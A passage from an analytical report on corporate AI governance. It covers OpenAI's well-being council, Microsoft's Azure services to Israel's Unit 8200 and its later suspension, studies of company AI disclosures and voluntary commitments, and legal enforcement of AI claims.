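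The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for an adult mode when it met in January. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

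OpenAI kept the plan after the council objected. It had already missed the December date, and in March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Staff and investors had also raised objections, and OpenAI was trying to focus on fewer products.

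OpenAI did what the council wanted, at least for the time being, but perhaps for other reasons. Executives may have given commercial reasons for a decision that the council had influenced, or they may have dropped the project as a distraction regardless of the council's advice. OpenAI could have made this clear by publishing the council's advice in January with a response. When advice stays confidential, neither the advisers nor the company can easily prove that it influenced a decision.

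### Comparing the causes

| Case | The body's power | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, 2022 | Review before release | Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without approval | A technical lock, and a duty to report breaches to directors |
| Axon's Ethics Board, 2022 | Advice | Axon announced a broader version of a project the Board had opposed | A duty to answer the Board publicly before announcing |
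| Axon's face matching, 2025 | Advice from 2019 | The company's promise had no conditions for ending it | An agreed error rate, and a fresh outside review |
| Google's outside council, 2019 | Advice | Google closed it after a dispute over its members | Independent appointments and rules for removal |
| Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, 2023 | Advice | Microsoft cut the team while speeding up releases | A named successor for each of its tasks |
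| Meta's chatbot standards, 2025 | Approval of the rules | Reviewers approved harmful rules | Reviewers with expertise in children's welfare |
| OpenAI's well-being council, 2026 | Advice | Its effect on the decision is unclear | Published advice and a published response |

More formal power would have made the clearest difference at Axon, where the Board had voted against a much smaller version of the project. It would not have changed the outcome at Meta, because the reviewers had approved the rules and would have used a veto to protect them. In the Indian case, the Board already had a claim to be consulted first, but Microsoft could proceed by ignoring it. The most important of the six tests of binding power in that case is whether work really stops until approval is given.

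Nothing prevented Google and Microsoft from closing their review bodies. Companies need some freedom to reorganise and to close committees that are no longer useful. But an advisory team is easiest to cut when the company is in a hurry, which is also when its products most need review. Montgomery's explanation was unusually frank about this.

Commercial pressure explains some of the six cases much better than others. It is explicit in the recording of Montgomery, and plausible in the hurry to launch the new Bing. Google's council collapsed over politics before it could hurt the company's business. Commercial priorities may even have helped OpenAI's council get its way.

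These cases are also a biased sample, because reporters write about resignations and leaked rules but rarely hear about products that reviewers quietly improved. The public knows the outcome of only a handful of Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews. Successes sometimes make the news, usually when a company has to abandon something it had already planned. For example, IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

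Some failures also stay hidden. The public did not learn of the test in India until 2024, and Microsoft's reported confirmation came only in 2026. Meta's standards became public only because someone gave them to Reuters. The six known cases therefore cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

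## Monitoring customers after approval: Microsoft and the Israeli military

Customers' plans can change after a review, especially when they buy general services such as storage, transcription and translation. A reviewer who approves a translation service for a defence ministry cannot know whether the ministry will translate supplier contracts or intercepted phone calls. A company that wants its principles to apply after the sale needs rules for customers and a way to detect violations. Microsoft had such rules when an Israeli intelligence unit began storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers, but it did not enforce them until journalists reported the practice.

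### What Microsoft prohibits and what it can see

An *acceptable use policy* is the part of a contract that lists what customers may not do with a company's technology. Microsoft's current policy for its online services prohibits customers from using them unlawfully or "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft may suspend a customer who does so, but only as far as reasonably necessary and normally after giving notice. Its *AI Code of Conduct* also prohibits any use of its AI services that can harm people, and requires human oversight of applications that could seriously affect someone, for instance by changing their legal position.

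These rules are hard to apply to an army. Microsoft says its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the acceptable use policy does not mention surveillance. The Israeli military says it follows international law, so it could deny that recording a population's calls violates anyone's rights. The AI code's ban on any use that can harm an individual is too broad. Taken literally, it would rule out most help with military operations, yet Microsoft sells AI services to armed forces.

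Microsoft can see what it bills for, such as how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services the customer buys. It also has its own contracts, emails and records of its engineers' work. It promises not to look at customers' stored data when it investigates a complaint like this one. A clause in its terms allows automated checks for violations in AI services, but does not cover ordinary storage. Microsoft cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what they do on other companies' clouds.

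The privacy promise matters to customers such as hospitals, which would hesitate to store patients' records with a company whose staff could open them whenever somebody made an accusation. But it also protects customers who break the rules, because the company can't tell from a bill for thousands of terabytes whether the files are recorded calls or copies of office documents.

*Human rights due diligence*, a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm to human rights linked to its business, can partly make up for a lack of access to customers' files. Microsoft endorses the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies are expected to do this work. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes regular risk assessments of products and sensitive regions, consultation with vulnerable groups, and formal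 impact assessments, usually by outside experts. Little of this requires seeing customers' files. For example, even without knowing what a military intelligence unit has stored, Microsoft staff could ask what the unit is likely to do with a large amount of storage.

### Employees' warnings and the May 2025 review

By 2024, Microsoft employees were publicly opposing the company's work with Israel through a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform). In October 2024, two members organised a lunchtime vigil at the company's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft fired them that evening. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the two employees compared the vigil to charity campaigns that Microsoft allowed. The company said only that it had followed internal policy.

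In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The AP also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own AI targeting systems.

Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. The company also disclosed that it had given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the attack, approving some requests and refusing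 others.

Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. It also did not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the reporters it was remarkable for a company to dictate terms of use to a government at war. Cindy Cohn, who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the transparency but found Microsoft's statement hard to reconcile with events in Gaza.

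The reviewers' finding of "no evidence" was weak because there was so much they could not examine. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what the ministry did on its own servers or on other companies' clouds. The company still concluded that it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

### The report on Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Their joint investigation was based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

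+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit within Azure. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls it could keep on its own servers. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

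Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the Israeli military said Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

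Microsoft had reasons to ask what the files contained, even if nobody at headquarters knew. According to +972 Magazine, the unit told the company that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. One intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what it was storing, but that this was easy to work out because the executives knew the unit had run out of space for audio files.

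### Covington's review and the suspension

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files.

On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft disabled some of the defence ministry's subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. This evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

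Business records can show that a ministry bought storage in a particular country, which engineers helped, and what they wrote to one another, but not whose calls were in the files. They may also reveal little about how officers used the recordings, and Microsoft did not say whether the recordings had helped the military choose targets. The company therefore suspended the services without establishing everything the journalists had alleged.

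Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. This is a sensible way around the privacy problem, because a customer can explain its own files without giving Microsoft access to them. Microsoft does not say how the ministry answered.

#### Why the May review missed it

Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Covington also learned from the newspaper's allegations which unit, country and kind of data to look for.

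This explains only part of the failure. The leaked documents were Microsoft's own, and the reviewers in May had examined company documents and interviewed employees. They either did not find the relevant records or did not recognise what the records meant.

The local managers best placed to warn headquarters may also have withheld information. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft investigators had visited the company's Israeli subsidiary to examine a claim that its managers had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, was leaving, several managers in its governance department had already left, and Microsoft France took temporary charge.

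Microsoft did not confirm any of this. Halverson reports in *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* that the company said only that Haimovich would embark on a new professional path. EFF still welcomed his departure as a signal that people could lose their jobs for violating Microsoft's human rights commitments, but objected that the public had to infer the connection. If his departure was a penalty, it is a poor warning to other managers because Microsoft will not acknowledge it.

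#### What the suspension achieved

The suspension was narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft stopped storing them.

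Microsoft may still have lost business. Globes estimated that by May 2026 the Israeli military's computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry was due to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale. But Microsoft had reasons to act besides its principles, including protests and possible legal trouble in Europe.

Microsoft could suspend the services partly because the ministry had bought them on standard commercial terms. Amazon and Google won Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, in 2021. Microsoft's bid failed because it would not accept all of Israel's demands, according to a Guardian report cited by GeekWire. Globes reports that the winners are believed to have accepted terms that make it difficult for them to cancel. A company that wants to enforce its acceptable use policy has to keep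 its right to suspend customers when it negotiates contracts, which is when its sales staff have the most reason to give up that right.

### The five follow-up steps

According to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), Microsoft published its final summary on 4 June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company also announced five steps, some based on Covington's suggestions and others on its own ideas. The table compares each step with four elements of an enforced policy, including a deadline because most of the steps were still promises.

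| Step | Named owner | Deadline | Published evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve human rights checks before national security contracts | An unidentified team | None, but work is under way | None | Microsoft does not say whether a failed check blocks the contract |
| Re-examine oversight of employees with security clearances in some countries outside the US | None | None | None | None stated |
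| Review acceptable use and national security policies periodically, and when circumstances change | The human rights team, for part of the work | None, and no fixed interval between reviews | None | Clearer routes for escalating concerns, with no stated result |
| Give employees more guidance on acceptable use | None | None | None | None stated |
| Let employees report concerns through "Trusted Technology Review" | The Trusted Technology group | Running since autumn 2025 | No count of reports or outcomes | The group follows up and may refer a report to another team |

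The reporting channel comes closest to an enforced policy. It is a section of Microsoft's Integrity Portal, where employees already report legal and workplace problems. Anyone who thinks a team is breaking the company's rules on developing or deploying technology can report it, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft's policy against retaliation applies. An engineer who suspected what Unit 8200's audio files were could have used it. But Microsoft does not say that the Trusted Technology group can suspend a customer or must tell employees what happened to their reports.

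Changes to contract reviews are moving more slowly. Smith told employees in autumn 2025 that Microsoft was strengthening the reviews, but a team was still developing the changes in June 2026. Microsoft does not say in its summary whether the existing process, or the separate Sensitive Uses programme, ever examined the work for Unit 8200. If reviewers approved that work, they might approve it again under a more efficient version of the same process.

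The step on security clearances may address a problem specific to this kind of customer. An employee with a foreign clearance can learn what a military unit is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a Guardian report that investigators had also looked at whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. Better guidance cannot remove a legal duty of secrecy, but Microsoft could reduce the risk by never having only employees with foreign clearances oversee an account.

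The periodic reviews matter most for monitoring because they could continue after a contract begins. Microsoft says its human rights team will reconsider what should trigger extra checks, particularly in conflict zones, but does not list the triggers. It plans to report progress on all five steps in its annual human rights report, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

### Criticism from rights groups, investors and employees

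Human rights organisations argued that Microsoft should have acted before the Guardian's report. Six of them, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and EFF, wrote to the company the day after the suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step, but said years of reports about Israel's surveillance of Palestinians had given Microsoft ample reason for heightened due diligence, the more thorough checks that the United Nations principles call for in conflicts. The groups asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses.

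In the letter, they called the risks "foreseeable and preventable" and argued that not knowing about the surveillance did not excuse the company. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its full findings and provide a remedy, including reparations, for affected Palestinians. Microsoft declined to comment on the letter, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide*. The groups have a strong case that the risks were foreseeable, since intercepting communications is one of Unit 8200's main jobs. Finding out which subscriptions the unit was using for it would still have taken an investigation.

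Investors made similar complaints about the 2026 summary before a shareholder vote due on 8 December. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) objects that Microsoft did not explain its methods or say whether the military had used the recordings to choose targets. It also objects that the company accepted no responsibility, offered no remedy and set no deadlines. The complaint about methods is only partly fair, because Microsoft had said which kinds of records the investigators used, though not how many people they interviewed, which years they covered or which AI services they found in use. Microsoft also left out the departures at its Israeli subsidiary, Microsoft Israel.

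Microsoft's treatment of protesters drew separate criticism. In late August 2025, while Covington was investigating, the company fired four employees. Two had joined a sit-in at Smith's office, and the others were among protesters who had set up encampments at its headquarters. Microsoft said the four had seriously breached company policies and the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. Smith said the company respected lawful expression.

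Investor Advocates for Social Justice counters that the dismissals look like retaliation and may discourage employees from reporting human rights problems. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza".

An employer can reasonably discipline people for occupying an executive's office, whatever their cause. The lunchtime vigil in 2024 is harder to judge because Microsoft never explained which rule its organisers had broken. The reporting channel depends on employees' trust. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against people who use it, but an employee who has read about flagged emails may doubt that an anonymous report will stay anonymous.

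Hossam Nasr, one of the employees fired after the vigil, called the suspension a "significant and unprecedented win" but added that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact. In August 2026, protest organisers were still demanding that the company cut its ties with the military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Microsoft has not agreed. It says it works with governments around the world, and it continues to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

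### Noticing misuse without reading files

Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, which Microsoft says its terms already prohibited. Employees' protests and the AP's report led only to a review that found nothing wrong. The Guardian's precise allegations then led Microsoft to investigate properly and disable the services within weeks.

Press reporting is an unreliable way to monitor customers. This investigation depended on leaked documents and intelligence officers willing to talk, and it concerned a war that reporters around the world were covering. A police force in a country with a weaker press could misuse the same services for much longer before anyone outside noticed.

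Microsoft could use its business records to find some of these cases earlier. For example, it could start a review whenever a military or intelligence customer is involved in an armed conflict and its use of AI services grows tenfold in a year, or when such a customer asks for a separate storage area in another country. The human rights team would ask the customer to explain in writing what the service was for, and Microsoft would suspend the service if no adequate answer arrived within, say, 30 days. If the AP and +972 figures are right, the Israeli military would probably have met both conditions by late 2024. Even a false answer would have given Microsoft's engineers a specific statement to compare with what they knew about the project.

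## What studies find about company practice

Individual cases such as Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 cannot show how companies usually behave. Researchers have studied this by counting what companies publish, surveying managers, scoring companies against their promises, and interviewing the staff who raise ethical concerns. They have learned much more about whether companies have policies and committees than about what effect these have.

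### What companies disclose

The largest count, by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. They chose mainly large companies, and took more of them from industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. A language model filled in a questionnaire for each company from public documents such as annual reports and privacy policies, answering only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the answers.

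The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental effects, examines 200 of the most influential technology companies. Its *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) reports that 77 of them had public AI principles in 2025, up from 52 in 2023. The Alliance noted in an earlier summary of the same data that only 24 explained how they governed AI internally.

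| What researchers looked for | 2,972 companies in all sectors | 200 technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | 43.7% report an AI strategy | 77 publish AI principles |
| A responsible body | 40% report oversight by the board or a committee | 24 explain their internal AI governance |
| Control over particular systems | 12.4% report a policy that a human must oversee AI systems, and 2.7% a formal registry of AI models | Not counted |
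| Human rights assessments of AI | 7% report doing them | None gives evidence of a comprehensive one |

Fewer companies report the practices that are closest to daily work. A board can state that it oversees AI in one sentence of an annual report, but to build a registry, somebody has to find and list every model. Without a registry, reviewers may not know which systems exist. Only 15.4% of the companies in the larger sample said they could trace a system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation. Neither count directly measures whether companies monitor systems after release. The registry and the human oversight policy come closest, but a company could have both without ever checking a system's results.

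About 31% of companies in the larger sample had a team or other resource dedicated to AI governance. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that 3.8% had an AI ethics committee, but it is unclear whether they mean 3.8% of all the companies or of those with a dedicated team or resource. They also report that 13% of companies follow a formal governance framework. One page gives 28.7% instead, which is probably a misprint, since the same figure appears later as the answer to a different question.

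The results also depend on each study's definitions. According to Wikirate's *About the data*, a technology company gets no credit for principles that appear only in its annual or sustainability report, or for adopting an international set without writing its own. The larger study accepted annual reports as evidence. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) found governance structures such as ethics committees at 41 of the 200 companies in 2024, compared with the 24 that explained their governance a year later. The second count probably required companies to explain more than that a committee existed, since it is unlikely that 17 companies closed theirs.

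Even the best disclosures contain little information about results. The World Benchmarking Alliance presents SAP as an example of good practice because every AI project there must pass an ethics assessment. SAP has assessed about 1,500 cases in recent years and declines projects that fall short of its standards, but the Alliance does not say how many SAP has declined.

### What managers report

Managers report much stronger AI governance than the public documents show. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes a survey of business leaders conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Only 5% had no department with primary responsibility for AI governance. Information security most often held that responsibility, at 21% of organisations,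 while 17% had assigned it to dedicated AI governance staff.

Part of the difference must come from companies' unpublished policies. Managers may also count a page of general advice as a policy, or describe their own organisation too favourably. The survey excluded China, and Stanford HAI does not give the number of respondents with the results, so it is hard to say how well the results represent companies in general.

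The same managers claimed less progress in putting their policies into practice. They rated their organisations on a four-point scale, where 2 means responsible AI practices are still being introduced and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 the year before.

Fairness was one of the most common principles in the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected in 2019, but in 2025 only 30% of respondents considered it a relevant risk for their organisation. The share working to reduce that risk fell from 29% to 22% in the same year that many more organisations adopted policies. Different people may have answered in the two years, which could explain some of the fall. Even so, the fall suggests that the spread of policies is not reliable evidence of progress on the problems they cover.

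### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

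The researchers first turned vague promises into yes-or-no questions. For example, one commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams". A company earned this point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The eight commitments produced 30 such questions. Two researchers answered each question separately for all 16 companies, agreed 75.6% of the time, and settled their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

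The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, received the point for empowering safety teams, one of the hardest to earn. Both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Every company, by contrast, reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

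Wang and colleagues judged whether documents proved that a team had authority, and companies are often vague about this, as described in earlier sections. The other 14 companies may therefore still have given their safety teams some power. Microsoft, for example, did not receive the point, although it required reviews of Sensitive Uses throughout this period.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed scores from before 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

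#### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, relies more on judgement. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

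No company graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index did better than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In governance and accountability, the best grade was a B, and four of the nine companies failed (Future of Life Institute's summary).

The panel's comments are more useful here than its grades. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. It also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The panel's evidence predates the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026, which might have changed some of these judgements.

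### Why silence counts as failure

The White House study gave a company zero for any promise it published no evidence of keeping, even if it had kept it. A company that kept 24 of the 30 parts of its commitments but documented only 12 would score 40%, while one that kept only 15 but documented them all would score 50%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. They defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. The rule also prevents a company from raising its score by publishing less, as it could if researchers gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt.

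The rule is least fair where companies have a good reason for secrecy. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, but publishing details of their defences might help a thief. (The study gives the average score for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.) Still, at least one company had published something on each part of this commitment, so some disclosure was possible.

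Scores can also be too high. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them passed because they made no models that produced either. Meta's partnerships with child safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The AI Safety Index partly avoids the problem by sending companies a questionnaire in which they can describe unpublished practices. Five of the nine completed it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that did not respond as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also received the only overall F grades. Companies with poor practices may be less willing to answer, or the panel may have marked non-respondents down for lack of information. The published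 grades do not show how far each explanation applies.

People who repeat these results can easily confuse companies that don't report a practice with companies that don't follow it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies do not *report* any assessment of AI's impact. In its own summary, Thomson Reuters wrote that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the evidence cannot establish.

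Changes over time can be misread in the same way. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If companies publish less, any score based on public documents will tend to fall, even if their reviewers work as before.

### Staff who raise concerns without authority

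Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, such as who gets listened to in meetings. The best-known studies are several years old and describe companies as they were before most of today's generative AI reviews and safety frameworks existed.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Most said their companies reacted to problems, often after bad publicity or pressure from regulators, and seldom looked for them in advance. Much of the work fell to individuals who did it on top of their official jobs. Their performance targets did not reward it, so time spent testing for bias, for example, could make an engineer look less productive.

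Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found similar problems. Staff responsible for ethics had to persuade product teams whose main concern was the next launch. Companies set numerical goals, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that this persuasion depended on. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, particularly for employees from marginalised groups.

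Employees who aren't ethics specialists also struggle to resolve ethical concerns. For *It's About Power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people in software work and interviewed 21. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs and partly because of what their employers rewarded.

These studies are good at explaining how an employee's concern fails to influence a decision, but they cannot show how often this happens. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated or committed, and researchers can rarely get the product manager's account or check whether the concern was justified.

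Newer surveys point to different obstacles. In the Stanford HAI survey for 2025, 59% of respondents blamed gaps in knowledge and training for slow progress on responsible AI, and 48% blamed a lack of money or staff. Only 26% mentioned resistance within the organisation, and 14% a lack of support from executives. Conditions may have improved since the interviews, but the survey's respondents were business leaders, who are less likely than junior ethics researchers to see leadership as the obstacle. Putting the same questions to both groups in the same companies would be a much better test of whether conditions have improved.

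Some recent evidence suggests that formal protection does not guarantee that staff can raise concerns freely. The Future of Life Institute's panel rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call this kind of gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work *decoupling*. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who developed the idea in 1977, argued that organisations often adopt structures because outsiders expect them to, then shield their ordinary work from those structures to keep it efficient. A company might set up an AI ethics committee because investors and customers expect one, while its engineers keep releasing products as before.

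Unlike ethics washing, decoupling does not require anyone to deceive the public. The people who wrote the policy may believe in it. The policy can fail because nobody gave the product teams time to follow it, or because their bonuses depend on something else.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In *policy–practice decoupling*, people do not follow the policy. In *means–ends decoupling*, they follow it, but it does not achieve its purpose. The invented hiring company could have either problem. Its team might skip the required comparison of men's and women's selection rates because the launch is on Friday. Or the team might make the comparison carefully every six months, but the harm continues because the program's real fault is that it marks down people who stopped working because of illness.

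The two problems need different remedies. A release gate would catch the skipped test but would not help the candidates with gaps in their careers, because the product would pass. Adding more reviewers to check compliance could even make the second problem worse by taking time away from finding out what else the program does. Meta's chatbot standards had this second problem, while Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India is closer to the first.

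Ali and colleagues used the idea of decoupling to explain what their interviewees described, and found gaps between policy and practice and between practice and outcomes. The large studies are much less able to detect either gap. Counting published policies shows only that the policies exist. The fall in work on fairness in the Stanford HAI survey is a weak sign that some policies do not reach daily practice. To detect a policy that people follow without effect, researchers would have to measure what happens to the people who use an AI system or are assessed with it, and none of the large studies does this.

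### Whether review reduces harm

None of these studies shows that a review body reduced harm. The closest evidence comes from the managers' survey. In 2025, 25% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had led to fewer incidents, up from 17% a year earlier, while 20% saw no significant effect of any kind. The question covered policies in general, so it would not separate the effect of a review board from the effects of staff training or better software.

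The answer is also hard to reconcile with the survey's other results, because far more organisations credited their policies with reducing incidents than reported having one. Only 8% reported any AI incident, the same share as in 2024. Some respondents may have counted minor errors that fell outside the survey's definition of an incident, or problems they believed they had prevented. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This could mean that their systems caused more harm, that they used more AI, or that their staff had become better at noticing problems.

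Comparing companies that have review bodies with those that do not would also be misleading. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 16.4% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion. Large companies also tend to have more AI products, users and journalists watching them, so they could have more reported incidents than small companies even if their reviewers prevented many.

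Reviews may be useful even though their benefits are unproven. Google's decision to withhold its speech models and the safeguards on Microsoft's radiology tool are reasonable precautions, even if nobody can count the frauds or misdiagnoses they prevented. Nobody has yet tested reviews the way hospitals test new safety procedures, but a large company could do so fairly easily. It could introduce a stricter review in 20 randomly chosen product teams six months before another 20, then compare the number of serious faults that outside testers found in each group's products. All 40 teams would eventually get the review, and low-risk products would be a safe place to start.

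## Enforcement by law, investors and outside auditors

A company that ignores its own AI principles usually owes nobody compensation, because it made the promise to the public in general. Regulators can still punish the company for false claims, and some newer laws require AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Shareholders can sue directors or vote to request a public report. Auditors can test a company's claims but rely on others to act on the findings.

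### False claims to customers and investors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about AI without an AI-specific law, because the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive practices. These include any claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. IntelliVision agreed not to repeat such claims without proper testing, but paid no fine.

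That is typical, because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, and large penalties follow if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that falsely claimed to have independent reviewers approve every release could face the same two steps, but there is no well-known such case. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service.

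False claims to investors can break securities law. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, accused them of exaggerating their use of AI. Investors can also sue for their losses. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement and that the falsehood caused the loss.

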